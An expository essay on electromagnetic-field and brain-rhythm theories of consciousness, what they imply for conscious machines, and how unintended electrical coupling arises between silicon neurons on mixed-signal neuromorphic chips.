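McFadden also thinks a single field explains why people can whistle while cycling but cannot do long division while chatting. In his view, unconscious circuits can work side by side because they are separate, but conscious tasks all use the same field, where two thoughts always interfere, like the ripples from two stones thrown into a pond.

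The comparison counts against his argument, because small ripples pass through each other unchanged. Hundreds of radio stations likewise share one electromagnetic field without trouble. Two signals in a field disrupt each other only if a receiver cannot separate them. A neuron cannot easily separate signals, but it is exposed mainly to fields generated nearby, so a thought in one part of the brain should hardly disturb a thought in another.

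This argument is also in tension with the one from unity. McFadden's explanation of unity requires the field to hold a face, a voice and a memory at once without confusing them, but his explanation of why people do one thing at a time requires that the field be unable to hold two thoughts at the same time.

Global workspace theory offers an account of the limit, although he writes that he knows of no theory based on neurons that does. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems, which compete for access to the broadcast. Long division and conversation would then interfere because both need the workspace, whether or not fields play any part in it.

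### What a linear field can compute

McFadden proposes that the field processes information by interference, in which overlapping signals strengthen or weaken one another. But electric fields in tissue are very nearly linear, so overlapping fields just add together, which can be useful but is not enough to make a decision.

McFadden's own example of a logic gate made from a field illustrates this. Two dipoles serve as inputs, and each either oscillates, which counts as 1, or stays silent, which counts as 0. Suppose that they oscillate in step and each adds one unit to the field at a receiver. The total there is 0, 1 or 2. The logical operation then depends entirely on how the receiver responds:

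| Receiver responds when the field is | Operation |
|---|---|
| above 1.5 | AND (both inputs are on) |
| above 0.5 | OR (at least one input is on) |
| between 0.5 and 1.5 | exclusive OR (exactly one input is on) |

The field is the same in every row. McFadden writes that the receiver "implements the AND rule", and in a brain the receiver is a neuron with a threshold.

A field theorist can fairly answer that dendrites also add up a neuron's inputs before it reaches a threshold, and nobody dismisses dendrites for that. A field could do many sums at once, weighted by distance and angle. The field and the cells would then compute together, much as dendrites and thresholds do, though wires with suitable weights could do the same sums. This would not establish McFadden's stronger claim that conscious thought is an algorithm in the field itself.

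The preprint *Resonance Cascades and Critical Avalanches* (2025) tries to fill this gap. In its equations, field patterns of different sizes exchange energy, as waves do in turbulent water. Fields as weak as the brain's do not interact like this on their own. Any exchange would have to pass through the membranes of neurons, so the theory would still depend on the cells as well as the field. The preprint is also unfinished, and some of its references are still the placeholder "cite".

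### Where one mind ends

A theory that identifies experience with the electromagnetic field has to explain why each person has a separate experience. This is called the boundary problem. The field has no natural edge. It fades gradually through the scalp and into the room, where it adds to the fields from other people's brains. Fields were attractive because they join everything inside one head, but nothing obvious limits that joining to a single head.

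One answer is McFadden's threshold, which counts only field changes strong enough to influence neuron firing. He considers it less arbitrary than the thresholds in other theories because researchers can measure it. But the strength required depends on how close each neuron is to firing and which way it points, so the neurons would determine where the boundary lies, and it would be blurred.

In resonance theory, the slowest rhythm that the parts share sets the boundary of a mind. If this means that a mind extends as far as a signal can travel in one cycle, its size depends on the signal. *Resonance Cascades and Critical Avalanches* gives the speed of fields in grey matter as 47 kilometres per second at about 10 hertz. A field would therefore travel 4.7 kilometres in one cycle, far beyond the brain. Signals in slow axons, at one metre per second, would travel 10 centimetres. That is about the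 right size for a brain, but the axons, rather than the field, would then set the boundary. Some resonance theorists accept that minds might merge. A paper in the 2024 collection proposes synchronised fields between people as a physical basis for "group consciousness".

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, look for a sharper boundary in the field's topology, the features of its shape that survive bending and stretching. A loop is either closed or open, and all observers agree on which. If part of the brain's field closed on itself, it could form a pocket with a definite boundary even though the field's strength varied smoothly across it. They offer this as an answer in principle, and experiments would still have to test it.

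It would solve the logical problem, but closed loops are hard to find in the brain's electric field. The field is quasi-static, so its lines always run down the slope of a potential and cannot return to their starting point. Magnetic field lines do form loops, but the brain's magnetic field is far too weak to affect neurons, so nobody could report an experience located in it. The electric field has other topological features, such as the surfaces that separate field lines running to different current sinks. But the brain has so many sinks that these surfaces would divide it into a huge number of tiny regions that changed from one millisecond to the next. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy would have to find a feature that encloses one large region and lasts as long as an experience.

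### Scanners and other outside fields

A common objection is that if experience is a field, strong outside fields should disrupt it. A typical hospital MRI scanner has a steady magnetic field of 3 tesla, about three trillion times the strongest magnetic field the brain usually produces outside the skull. People lie in such scanners without any obvious change in what they think or see.

Pockett replies, and McFadden repeats, that outside fields barely change the EEG because they generally do not match the frequency and strength of brain rhythms. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* reports another reply, that the conductive fluid around the brain shields it. The fluid weakens outside electric fields but doesn't stop a steady magnetic field, which passes through the whole head. A better answer is that a steady magnetic field does not polarise membranes. The scanner's switching magnets do induce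 electric fields, but mostly at frequencies too high for neurons to follow well.

This explains why the neurons carry on as usual, but not why experience would stay the same if it were the electromagnetic field, which the scanner has changed enormously. A field theorist can avoid this problem by identifying experience only with the pattern of the electric field, as Pockett more or less does. The alternative is to say that the patient's experience does change but the patient cannot say so, because the neurons that control speech are working as before. Few people would want to defend that view.

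Hunt and Jones respond to the objection that magnetic pulses and weak currents through the scalp can alter perception and thought, which they argue would be impossible if the brain's own fields had no effects. But the applied field acts on neurons directly, and a stronger field could affect them even if the brain's own field is too weak to matter. McFadden wrongly describes the fields from magnetic pulses as similar in size to the brain's own. The pulses typically induce about 100 volts per metre in the cortex, while most natural rhythms produce a few volts per metre at most.

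Better evidence comes from Dominique Durand's group, which found that slow waves could cross a cut in slices of hippocampus. According to Hunt and Jones, the group later stopped similar waves from crossing by cancelling the incoming field at the cut. This supports the idea that the tissue's own field carried the waves, but it is not evidence about experience. In Nautilus' *Are the Brain’s Electromagnetic Fields the Seat of Consciousness?* (2020), Koch doubted the statistics and the size of the effect in the group's first study, and Hunt conceded that it was far too early to be confident that fields are the seat of consciousness.

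### Which fields are conscious?

Every toaster has an electromagnetic field. The theories give different reasons for treating a toaster differently from a brain, and so they differ about what a conscious machine would need:

| Theory | What an ordinary object's field lacks | What a conscious machine would need |
|---|---|---|
| CEMI | complex information, and the power to communicate it | a field that combines information and acts back on the circuits |
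| Pockett's | the right spatial pattern | hardware that produces the same pattern |
| Hales's | the kind of field structure that brain cells make | components that make the same fields at the same scales |
| Resonance | very little, since it already has a trace of mind | fields that resonate together as a brain's do |

Pockett suggests that overlapping beams of radiation could one day create the right field pattern at a distance. If the pattern alone is enough for consciousness, the beams would produce an experience, such as hearing a click, in a place with no brain or machine. McFadden would disagree, because he thinks a conscious field must have access to something like a motor system. But this requirement makes consciousness depend partly on what the field does, which is close to functionalism.

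The theories also disagree about whether simple fields have any experience. McFadden denies that a toaster has any. Jones and Hunt, in *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia*, still read his theory as a form of panpsychism, because they take him to mean that information is conscious at every level. *Conscious simultaneity with continuous motion*, which defends a rival theory, argues that field theories in general have difficulty explaining the felt quality of experience without panpsychism. Poom, who is sympathetic to field theories, admits that most of them do not specify which field configurations are conscious, which makes them hard to test.

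### Does general intelligence need a field?

In a 2025 paper, McFadden argues that general intelligence comes from consciousness, and that consciousness needs a field that acts back on the circuits producing it. Engineers design computers to prevent this feedback, so he infers that conventional computers cannot have general intelligence, however complex they become. He thinks that a brain without a conscious field cannot form complex, integrated concepts and can do only specialised work such as coordinating muscles.

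McFadden gives three examples of problems that he says ordinary computers can't solve: understanding a line by the war poet Wilfred Owen, seeing what is wrong with a drawing of an impossible triangle, and freeing a rope from the spokes of a bicycle wheel. His evidence for them is uneven. He cites studies from 2024 on the triangle and similar illusions. The rope example comes from a 2018 article by the AI researcher Gary Marcus. For the poem, McFadden only imagines what a computer would answer.

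Digital AI has since done things that his argument rules out. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. OpenAI released the proof on 6 October 2026, along with a formal version in Lean, a proof-checking program. The mathematician Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports on a study in *Science* in which the company's system MAI-DxO worked through simulated medical cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases it was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for generalist physicians with reference materials. Both tasks require combining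 many pieces of information into one idea, and both systems ran on ordinary digital hardware.

McFadden could reply that neither system has untangled a rope. But if ropes are still difficult for robots, that is the opposite of what his theory predicts. He assigns abstract thought to the conscious field and the coordination of movement to the unconscious mind, which he compares to a conventional computer. Yet digital machines have become very good at abstract thought, while physical dexterity has remained hard for them.

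This evidence does not settle whether digital machines experience anything. If general intelligence requires consciousness, these systems are evidence that consciousness does not require a brain-like field. If general intelligence is possible without consciousness, a machine could prove theorems without feeling anything, and a field theory of experience could still be true. McFadden could accept this second possibility more easily, but he would have to give up his argument that computers' lack of general intelligence is a sign that they are not conscious.

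## The view that consciousness depends on whole-brain rhythms

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks that large-scale electrical rhythms help to make a brain conscious, but he does not identify experience with the electromagnetic field. He treats the rhythms as an activity of the nervous system, alongside the signals that particular neurons send each other. He therefore does not have to say where the field ends or how it combines colours and sounds, though he still has to explain what the rhythms contribute and why a computer programmed to imitate them would not have them.

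### Targeted signals and diffuse rhythms

In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, a talk for New York University, Godfrey-Smith (2023) calls his position the neural dynamics of subjectivity. One part concerns point of view, which animals have because evolution gave them senses, the ability to act, and processing that links the two. The other concerns nervous systems, which combine targeted signals with large-scale dynamic patterns. In the abstract of his 2024 paper, which appears in New Savanna's *Inferring Consciousness in Phylogenetically Distant Organisms* (2025), he treats the special architecture of vertebrate brains as inessential.

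Neurons send targeted signals across synapses to particular cells. The brain also has slower, large-scale rhythms that aren't directed at any particular cell. Ions move back and forth across the membranes of a great many cells, mostly in amounts too small to cause a spike, and an EEG picks up the combined rhythm. Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, argues that these rhythms are more than a large-scale view of the targeted signals. Spikes and rhythms affect each other but are partly distinct. He admits that the physical basis of the rhythms is controversial.

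Rhythms and targeted signals are not fully separate. Most of the local field potential comes from synaptic currents, and other neurons' spikes cause most of those, so much of any rhythm consists of the effects of targeted signals. The rest includes the tendency of some membranes to oscillate by themselves, chemicals that diffuse through the fluid, and ephaptic coupling. A membrane's own oscillation can affect spikes without the external field, because an input that arrives near the peak of the cycle is more likely to make the cell fire. Godfrey-Smith's view could therefore be true even if the brain's field has no effect on neurons. Strong ephaptic coupling would still support his view, since it would let whole populations of neurons influence each other without targeted signals.

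### Evidence from people and other animals

Human brain rhythms change with sleep, anaesthesia and attention. Godfrey-Smith accepts that this proves little, since the rhythms might be a by-product, like the hum of an old computer, or might only keep the brain's activity under control without contributing to thought or feeling. The best-known proposal for a larger role, that fast gamma rhythms bind the features of a visual scene together, remains disputed. He puts more weight on recent work in which current applied through the scalp made a slow rhythm more synchronised and people did better at memory tasks. This is evidence that the timing of brain activity matters for memory, but it does not show that the rhythms contribute to feeling.

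Consciousness cannot depend on the size of a rhythm, because some of the largest occur in deep sleep. The Perturbational Complexity Index, a measure in *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand*, is more promising. Researchers give the brain a magnetic pulse and calculate how complex the EEG response is. In conscious people the response spreads widely and differs from place to place, while in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics it stays local or looks much the same everywhere. Large-scale dynamics are therefore clearly related to consciousness. But the response travels mostly along axons, so a theory based only on targeted signals can explain the result just as well.

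Godfrey-Smith's more distinctive evidence comes from insects, especially from Bruno van Swinderen's laboratory at the University of Queensland. In a 2003 experiment, an object moving through a fruit fly's view evoked a 20 to 30 hertz rhythm and a slower wave in the fly's brain. The fast response depended on the object's shape, while the slow one depended on its brightness against the background. Reward changed only the fast response, and only that response became much weaker in a sleep-like state.

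Martyna Grabowska and her colleagues took this further in 2020 by showing flies two objects that flickered at different rates. As *Competing visual flicker reveals attention-like rivalry in the fly brain* explains, each flicker produces a signal at its own frequency in the brain recording, and researchers can use these "frequency tags" to follow attention in flies as they do in people. Flies usually prefer the larger object. When the experimenters used light to activate a reward circuit and paired this with the smaller object, the flies attended more to it, and the 20–30 hertz rhythm synchronized with its flicker. Van De Poll and van Swinderen, in *Balancing Prediction and Surprise*, suggest that evolution may have conserved this mechanism.

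However, the experimenters manipulated the reward circuit, not the rhythm, so the rhythm may have followed the fly's attention without directing it, as Godfrey-Smith himself points out. *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals* raises the possibility that the fast activity reflects automatic sorting of objects into good and bad, with no experience involved.

The evidence on sleep covers a wider range of animals. *Oscillatory brain activity in spontaneous and induced sleep stages in flies* reports that rhythms of 7 to 10 hertz grow stronger when a fly falls asleep. *Wake-like skin patterning and neural activity during octopus sleep* (Pophale, Shimizu and colleagues, 2023) describes two stages of sleep in octopuses, each with its own pattern of brain activity. The octopus and vertebrate lineages split about 550 million years ago and evolved large brains independently.

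The presence of these rhythms in so many kinds of animals can be used as evidence for or against the view. If rhythms accompany sleep and attention in brains with such different layouts, they may have an important function in all of them. But even *Hydra*, a relative of the jellyfish with at most a few thousand neurons, has large-scale rhythms, which suggests that nervous systems oscillate easily whether or not the rhythms are useful. Godfrey-Smith replies that the link with sleep and attention is as widespread as the rhythms themselves. He also expects consciousness to come in degrees, with no sharp line between animals that have it and animals that do not, so a trace of the right activity in *Hydra* is not much of a problem for his view.

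He also argues from what experience is like. At any moment a person has an "experiential profile" that includes the focus of attention as well as background sounds, bodily feelings, mood and energy. A brain-wide pattern that many influences adjust at once would have a similar structure. The resemblance is suggestive, but many other things have a global state that many influences adjust, including the weather and artificial networks with feedback connections but no rhythms.

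The philosopher Ned Block asked Godfrey-Smith why the constant flicker of electric lights and screens has no obvious effects on experience, given that flicker can affect brain rhythms. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question but does not answer it. Part of an answer is that most lamps flicker too fast for the cortex to follow well. Strong flicker at around 10 hertz does make many people see colours and patterns that are not there, but it also changes how their neurons fire, so this effect does not show that the rhythm is responsible.

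### Biological computationalism

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru reach a similar position by asking what kind of computation a brain performs. In their summary, Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), they describe three properties of biological computation. It is hybrid, because discrete events such as spikes interact with continuous changes in voltage, chemistry and fields. It is inseparable by scale, because no level of the brain works independently of the levels above and below. It is also grounded in metabolism, because a limited energy supply shapes how the whole system is organised.

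Inseparability is the most important of these for hardware. The same program can run on two different processors because a layer of agreed instructions separates the program from the circuits. If both processors carry out the instructions correctly, the result does not depend on the shape of their transistors. Milinkovic and Aru think the brain has no such layer, so giving a neuron different ion channels, or making the fluid around it more resistive, changes the computation itself. They list "emergent electromagnetic interactions" among the brain's basic computational operations, and they do not think an abstract algorithm can leave these out as details.

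In Milinkovic and Aru's recorded talk *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, Milinkovic gives the example of neurons that never spike and instead respond to many incoming spikes with one smoothly varying voltage. This voltage can carry more information per second than a train of spikes and uses less energy. He also counts ephaptic coupling as a continuous process.

He also describes a statistical measure of the dependence between a brain's small-scale and large-scale activity. He and his colleagues found that this dependence was generally stronger in waking than in sleep or anaesthesia. Ketamine was an exception and sometimes increased it, which fits the theory reasonably well, since people on ketamine often report vivid dreams. But the measure was low in REM sleep, when people have many of their most vivid dreams. This fits the theory badly and suggests that the measure may track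 wakefulness better than it tracks experience.

Milinkovic is right that digital machines can only approximate a continuous process, but they can make the approximation much finer than the brain's own noise. A computer can store a neuron's voltage to a millionth of a millivolt, so rounding is unlikely to explain whatever such a simulation gets wrong. Milinkovic and Aru therefore need the stronger claim that a continuous process has to take place physically, in its own time, and that calculating its course is not enough.

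SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) asks why this should be true of consciousness when it is not true of other bodily functions, such as controlling movement. (The blog tentatively credits the point to the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau.) Motor control in animals also uses spikes, continuous voltages and scarce energy, yet digital controllers can move a robot's arm. Milinkovic and Aru could answer that experience is different because it is not an output. That may be right, but the general account of how brains compute does not establish it, so they need a separate argument about experience. Milinkovic calls the three properties at best necessary for consciousness, and neither he nor Aru thinks that only living things can have them.

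### If rhythms matter for what they do

A functionalist can accept nearly all of this evidence and still disagree about machines. If rhythms matter because they make many neurons ready to fire at the same time, keep distant areas in step, and let many influences adjust one overall state, then anything with the same effects should serve equally well. A program could give each artificial neuron a variable for its readiness to fire, raise and lower these variables together, and let every spike feed back on the rhythm. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* makes the general point that a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function.

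Godfrey-Smith answers that a computer that models a rhythm does not have that rhythm. The numbers in its memory represent a voltage that rises and falls across billions of membranes, but nothing in the machine rises and falls that way. The philosopher John Searle similarly argued that a program that simulates a stomach will not digest a pizza.

Whether the comparison is fair depends on what consciousness is like. A simulation of digestion does not digest any food, but a simulated calculator really does add. If experience is a matter of organisation, as addition is, a good enough simulation has it, but if it is more like digestion, a simulation does not. The evidence from flies and octopuses cannot settle this, because it concerns which processes accompany sleep and attention in animals, not whether other processes could replace them. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous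 Systems*, a machine with brain-like diffusion or feedback need not feel anything, and success in building these into machines does not show that animals can do without them.

Godfrey-Smith believes that a brain and a computer never do exactly the same things, and that the differences matter for consciousness. He does not believe that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and differ in whether they are conscious. A functionalist thinks that a fairly coarse description of the brain's causal organisation captures everything relevant to consciousness. The two sides disagree about how much detail the description has to include, and whether it has to include the rhythms as physical events.

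### Replacing neurons one at a time

In 1980, Zenon Pylyshyn proposed the best-known argument that the physical material does not matter to consciousness, and David Chalmers later developed it. In the argument, a surgeon replaces a person's neurons one by one with silicon parts. Each part receives the same inputs as the old cell and sends the same outputs at the same times, so the person keeps talking and acting as before. If silicon cannot support experience, experience must either vanish when one particular cell is replaced or fade gradually. But in both cases the person keeps saying, sincerely as far as anyone can tell, that everything looks normal. It seems more plausible that experience remains.

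Block objects that this begs the question, because the two sides disagree about whether experience can change while behaviour stays the same. He also lists ways neurons affect each other that an electronic part would struggle to copy, such as transmitters that seep slowly through the fluid between cells and molecules that pass through gap junctions, though he sets these aside for the sake of argument.

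Godfrey-Smith takes such details into account. Functional similarity comes in degrees, and he thinks nothing made of a different material could be a perfect functional duplicate. A replacement might respond a millisecond late, or two processes might be slightly less synchronised. These differences would accumulate as the surgery went on, so nobody can assume experience would stay the same.

Chalmers replies that neurons are noisy, so "a close approximation is as good as the real thing." An electronic part only has to stay within the range of responses the original cell might have given. Godfrey-Smith counters that neurons also change every time they are used, so small differences would compound. But noise would also make two copies of the same living brain diverge, and nobody would conclude from this that one of them was losing consciousness.

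A missing electric field is a harder case for Chalmers because the error is systematic. If half the pyramidal cells in a patch of cortex were replaced by parts that handle synaptic signals perfectly but drive no current through the surrounding fluid, a slow rhythm that used to produce a field of one volt per metre would produce about half that. By the usual conversion, the field's effect on each remaining neuron's voltage would shrink by 0.05 to 0.1 millivolts, which shifts a spike by up to a millisecond if the voltage is rising slowly. That is well within a single neuron's noise, but every aligned neuron in the patch would lose the same voltage at the same moment. Each part would pass Chalmers's test while the patch as a whole became less synchronised.

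To avoid this, a replacement part would also have to measure the potential along the path where the old cell's dendrites ran and adjust its spikes accordingly. It would have to drive the right currents into the fluid at the right depths, too, so that the remaining neurons were exposed to the same field. These requirements make the surgery much harder, but they do not refute the argument, because a functionalist can add them to the specification.

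The field becomes a separate issue only once the last neuron has been replaced, because no living cell then needs the currents in the fluid. The engineers could switch the currents off and send each part the same information by wire, and behaviour would not change. A functionalist would say that nothing important had happened, while a field theorist would have to say that the person lost consciousness when the currents stopped, even though they went on behaving as before. Godfrey-Smith need not agree with either. The rhythm would survive without the field if the parts still had real voltages that rose and fell together and interacted with their spikes, but not if each part merely looked up a number that set when it fired.

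### Replaying a recorded brain

Pylyshyn's surgeon changes the brain's material but keeps the causal relations between its parts. In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) imagine the reverse. A woman sees a green light and presses a button to report it while a machine records every spike in her brain. The machine then replays the recording through an electrode in each neuron, forcing the neuron's voltage to follow its recorded course. All her neurons fire as before and she presses the button again, but the machine now determines each spike, regardless of what the other neurons do. Gidon and colleagues ask whether she sees green during the replay.

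If she does, the experimenters block all her synapses with light, so that no neuron can influence another through them, and run the replay again. Then they cut out her visual cortex and replay the recording into both it and the rest of her brain. Each neuron still fires exactly as it did, so anyone who thinks that spikes alone produce experience has to say that she still sees green. By the same reasoning, she would see it even if her neurons were scattered around the world. Gidon and colleagues think that many neuroscientific theories have no principled way to avoid this conclusion.

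Integrated information theory avoids the problem at the first replay, because it identifies consciousness with the power of a system's parts to affect each other, and the replay overrides that power. According to Gidon and colleagues, if the earlier steps leave the relevant field unchanged, field theories imply that she would stay conscious until the surgery, because only the surgery changes the brain's shape and therefore its field.

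Blocking the synapses would break that condition, because shutting the receptor channels would stop the synaptic currents that produce most of the field. The electrodes would supply current at the cell bodies instead, which would keep the spikes but produce a very different field. On a field theory, her experience should therefore change at the second step, before any cutting. To keep the field as it was, the machine would also have to replay the currents along every dendrite.

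Godfrey-Smith's view seems to give the same answer for a different reason. The voltages at the cell bodies would still rise and fall in the same rhythm as before, but the rhythm and the spikes would no longer affect each other, because the recording would fix both. If consciousness depends on that interaction, a perfect copy of the pattern is not enough.

A simulation in a later paper, *Does neural computation feel like something?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2025), shows why the first step is harder to judge. It modelled a "brain" of five neurons with two inputs. Green light switched on both inputs and made all five neurons fire, while red or blue light switched on one input and made a single neuron fire. The activity recorded under green light was then replayed through a simulated voltage clamp, a device that injects current only when a neuron's voltage departs from a commanded value. Under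 red light, the clamp supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired as if the light were green. Under green light, the neurons' voltages already matched the recording, so the clamp injected nothing.

In that last case, every neuron fires from its usual causes, and the clamp monitors the neurons without affecting them. But the network can no longer respond differently to red, so by the usual definition it no longer performs the same computation. A functionalist who ties experience to computation seems forced to say that a device that does nothing can change or abolish experience. Gidon and colleagues call the device a counterfactual eraser because it removes only what would have happened under other conditions.

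A functionalist can reasonably reply that an idle clamp is still connected and ready to act, so the whole system has different causal powers, just as a car with a speed limiter differs from one without it even when both are going slowly. It is still odd that what someone feels now should depend on a clamp that never acts. The view that experience depends on the activity actually taking place avoids this oddity. The rhythms, the spikes and the interactions between them are the same whether the clamp is on or off, so the experience should be the same too.

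### What a circuit would need

Godfrey-Smith thinks that no existing hardware he knows of could support consciousness, but that a suitable machine might not have to be alive. Anil Seth disagrees, arguing in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. IAI News introduced Godfrey-Smith's 2026 essay, under the title *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, with the stronger suggestion that perhaps only living brains can be conscious. Saad's *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* argues that most proposed links between biology and consciousness leave open whether a machine could be conscious, but that a strict requirement for biological states, which Godfrey-Smith does not impose, would settle the question.

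He asks for nodes with something like a cell membrane, so that their physical state can oscillate, and for a system whose parts have sizes and shapes that affect how the rhythms continue. Stimuli must be able to disturb the overall pattern, and the pattern must interact with the signals between nodes. Milinkovic and Aru would add that energy limits should shape the computation, and they mention neuromorphic, fluid-based and field-based devices as possibilities.

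An ordinary processor has one real electrical rhythm, the clock signal that keeps its circuits in step. This signal spans the chip and affects everything the chip does, but the computation does not normally affect the signal, which runs at the same rate whether the processor is sorting names or simulating a brain. A brain's rhythms, by contrast, change with what the animal sees and does.

A field theorist asks for something different, and the two requirements come apart in some kinds of circuit:

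| Circuit | Godfrey-Smith's view | Field theories |
|---|---|---|
| A processor that calculates spikes and rhythms | Not enough, because it only represents the rhythms | Not enough, because its own field has a different pattern |
| Analog neurons with voltages that oscillate together, joined by wires | Possibly enough | Not enough, unless the wires happen to make the right field |
| A device that makes a brain-like field with no effect on its own parts | Not enough | Enough for Pockett if the pattern is right, but not for CEMI |
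| Analog neurons in a shared conductor that acts back on them | Possibly enough, if rhythms arise and affect the spikes | Possibly enough, if the field has the right structure |

The two views differ most clearly over wired analog neurons. Engineers could shield every wire in such a circuit so that almost no field passed between the neurons, and the circuit could still have a rhythm that spread through the whole device and changed when its neurons fired. Godfrey-Smith would have no obvious reason to object to the shielding, but a field theorist would, because it would remove the only part of the machine that could be conscious.

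## Unintended coupling between neurons on mixed-signal chips

No chip is perfectly shielded, so silicon neurons pick up some crosstalk. If any current chip has an accidental version of ephaptic coupling, it is most likely a mixed-signal chip, because its neurons have real voltages that a small disturbance can shift.

### How silicon neurons communicate

BrainScaleS-2, a mixed-signal chip from Heidelberg University, has 512 neuron circuits. *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity* (Pehle, Billaudelle and colleagues, 2022) explains that each neuron's membrane voltage is the voltage across a capacitor. Synapse circuits feed current into the capacitor, a leak drains it, and the neuron emits a digital pulse when the voltage crosses a threshold.

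From there the signal is digital. According to *Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* (2020), a circuit shared by a group of neurons captures the pulse, puts pulses in order if several neurons fire at once, and converts each into a coded message. A router delivers the message to a row of synapses. Each synapse compares the address in the message with one in its memory, and only synapses whose addresses match release current into their neurons.

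BrainScaleS-2 runs about 1,000 times faster than a brain, so a microsecond on the chip represents a millisecond of neural activity. *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (2025) reports that a spike takes less than 1.3 microseconds to reach another chip. *Mixed-signal implementation of feedback-control optimizer for single-layer Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) uses DYNAP-SE, a mixed-signal chip that runs at roughly the speed of biological neurons. It has 1,024 neurons, and each can store the addresses of up to 64 inputs.

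On both chips, a message records which neuron fired but not how far its voltage had risen. A small disturbance to one neuron can therefore affect the rest of the network only if it adds or removes a spike or changes when one occurs.

SpiNNaker2, from TU Dresden and the University of Manchester, is fully digital. Its processor cores update each neuron's stored voltage in regular steps. Its wires also pick up stray voltages, but the logic removes them. If a wire at 0 volts rises by 0.05 volts on a chip with a 0.8-volt supply, the output of the next gate barely changes, because a gate responds strongly only to inputs near the middle of its range. The gate after that reduces the error further. Many larger disturbances also have no effect, because storage circuits copy their inputs only when the clock ticks and the disturbances die away before the next tick.

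A disturbance on a digital chip therefore normally has no effect, but one large enough to flip a bit causes an error. The size of the error depends on which bit flips, not on the size of the disturbance, so a digital neuron has no equivalent of the small, graded shift that a field produces in a real neuron. Such errors can happen. In *Substrate Coupling in Digital Circuits in Mixed-Signal Smart-Power Systems*, Secareanu, Warner and colleagues (2004) studied how high-power analog circuits disturb digital circuits on the same chip.

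### Capacitance between neighbouring wires

Two wires with an insulator between them form a capacitor, whether or not the designer wants one. When the voltage on one wire jumps, it moves charge on the other. If the other wire belongs to a neuron's membrane capacitor, the membrane voltage changes by

ΔV = ΔV_source × C_c / (C_c + C_node)

Here ΔV_source is the jump on the first wire, C_c is the stray capacitance between the two, and C_node is the rest of the membrane's capacitance. The formula holds for jumps that are fast compared with the membrane's leak. Suppose a digital wire switches by 1.8 volts, the stray capacitance is 1 femtofarad and the rest of the membrane's capacitance is 500 femtofarads. The membrane voltage then jumps by 1.8 × 1/501 volts, or about 3.6 millivolts.

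Crosstalk of 3.6 millivolts is about ten times the size of a typical ephaptic shift, but silicon neurons also work over a wider range of voltages. *Large-Scale Neuromorphic Spiking Array Processors* gives the distance from reset to threshold in the first generation of BrainScaleS as about 500 millivolts, so the crosstalk covers 0.7 per cent of it. In a living neuron, an ephaptic shift of 0.2 to 0.5 millivolts covers 1.3 to 3.3 per cent of the distance to threshold if the neuron is 15 millivolts below it, and 1 to 2.5 per cent if it is 20 millivolts below. In these examples, crosstalk is slightly weaker than ephaptic coupling in relative terms.

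The result depends heavily on the layout. If ten such wires switched in the same direction at once, the membrane would jump by about 35 millivolts, or 7 per cent of its range. If half rose while half fell, the effects would cancel. Smaller circuit nodes are far more sensitive. With a capacitance of 10 femtofarads instead of 500, a single wire would shift the voltage by more than 160 millivolts.

The effect of a voltage shift depends as much on its duration as on its size. When a digital pulse ends, its fall removes nearly all the charge that its rise added. Suppose that on a chip running 1,000 times faster than the brain, a neuron's membrane voltage climbs steadily by 500 millivolts to threshold in 10 microseconds, equivalent to 10 milliseconds in the brain. The voltage is within 3.6 millivolts of threshold only for the last 0.07 microseconds. A pulse during that time can make the neuron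 fire slightly early, but a brief pulse at any other time has almost no effect. A slow brain rhythm shifts the voltage for tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so it is much more likely to change when a neuron fires.

Membranes can also couple directly to each other. If a capacitance of 1 femtofarad joined two neighbouring neurons, one neuron's reset from threshold would lower the other's voltage by about 1 millivolt and slightly delay its next spike. This is perhaps the on-chip effect most like two neurons influencing each other through a field, although it is weak and affects only particular neighbours.

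Some silicon neurons are more sensitive to voltage disturbances because they represent signals as very small currents that depend exponentially on the voltage at a transistor's control terminal, the gate. In DYNAP-SE's neurons, a shift of 3.6 millivolts at the gate changes the current by about 10 per cent. A disturbance can therefore have a larger effect than its share of the voltage range suggests.

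### Noise through the silicon

All the transistors on a chip normally share one piece of conductive silicon, the substrate. When digital gates switch, some current enters the substrate through the capacitance of their transistors and through the contacts that connect the substrate to ground. This current spreads and changes the potential beneath other transistors. That alters the current they carry, because the silicon under a transistor acts as a weak second gate.

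Electrical noise spreads through a chip's silicon substrate much as current spreads through brain tissue by volume conduction. A typical lightly doped substrate, one with few added impurities, conducts roughly 20 times as well as grey matter, and noise in it weakens with distance. Some chips instead have a thin layer of lightly doped silicon on top of a heavily doped bulk that conducts thousands of times better than grey matter. Noise that reaches the bulk spreads across the whole chip with little loss, so moving a sensitive circuit further from the noise source hardly helps.

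Although a uniform change in potential has no effect on a neuron's membrane voltage, it can also alter a transistor's current, because the transistor's other terminals connect to wires whose potential need not change with the substrate's.

### Supply lines and heat

When many gates switch together, they draw a burst of current. Supply wires have resistance and inductance, so the voltage at the far end briefly drops. A burst of 10 milliamperes through 1 ohm of wiring lowers the supply voltage by 10 millivolts. The drop reaches every circuit on that part of the supply almost at once. In an analog neuron, it can shift the threshold or the currents that control the leak and the synapses.

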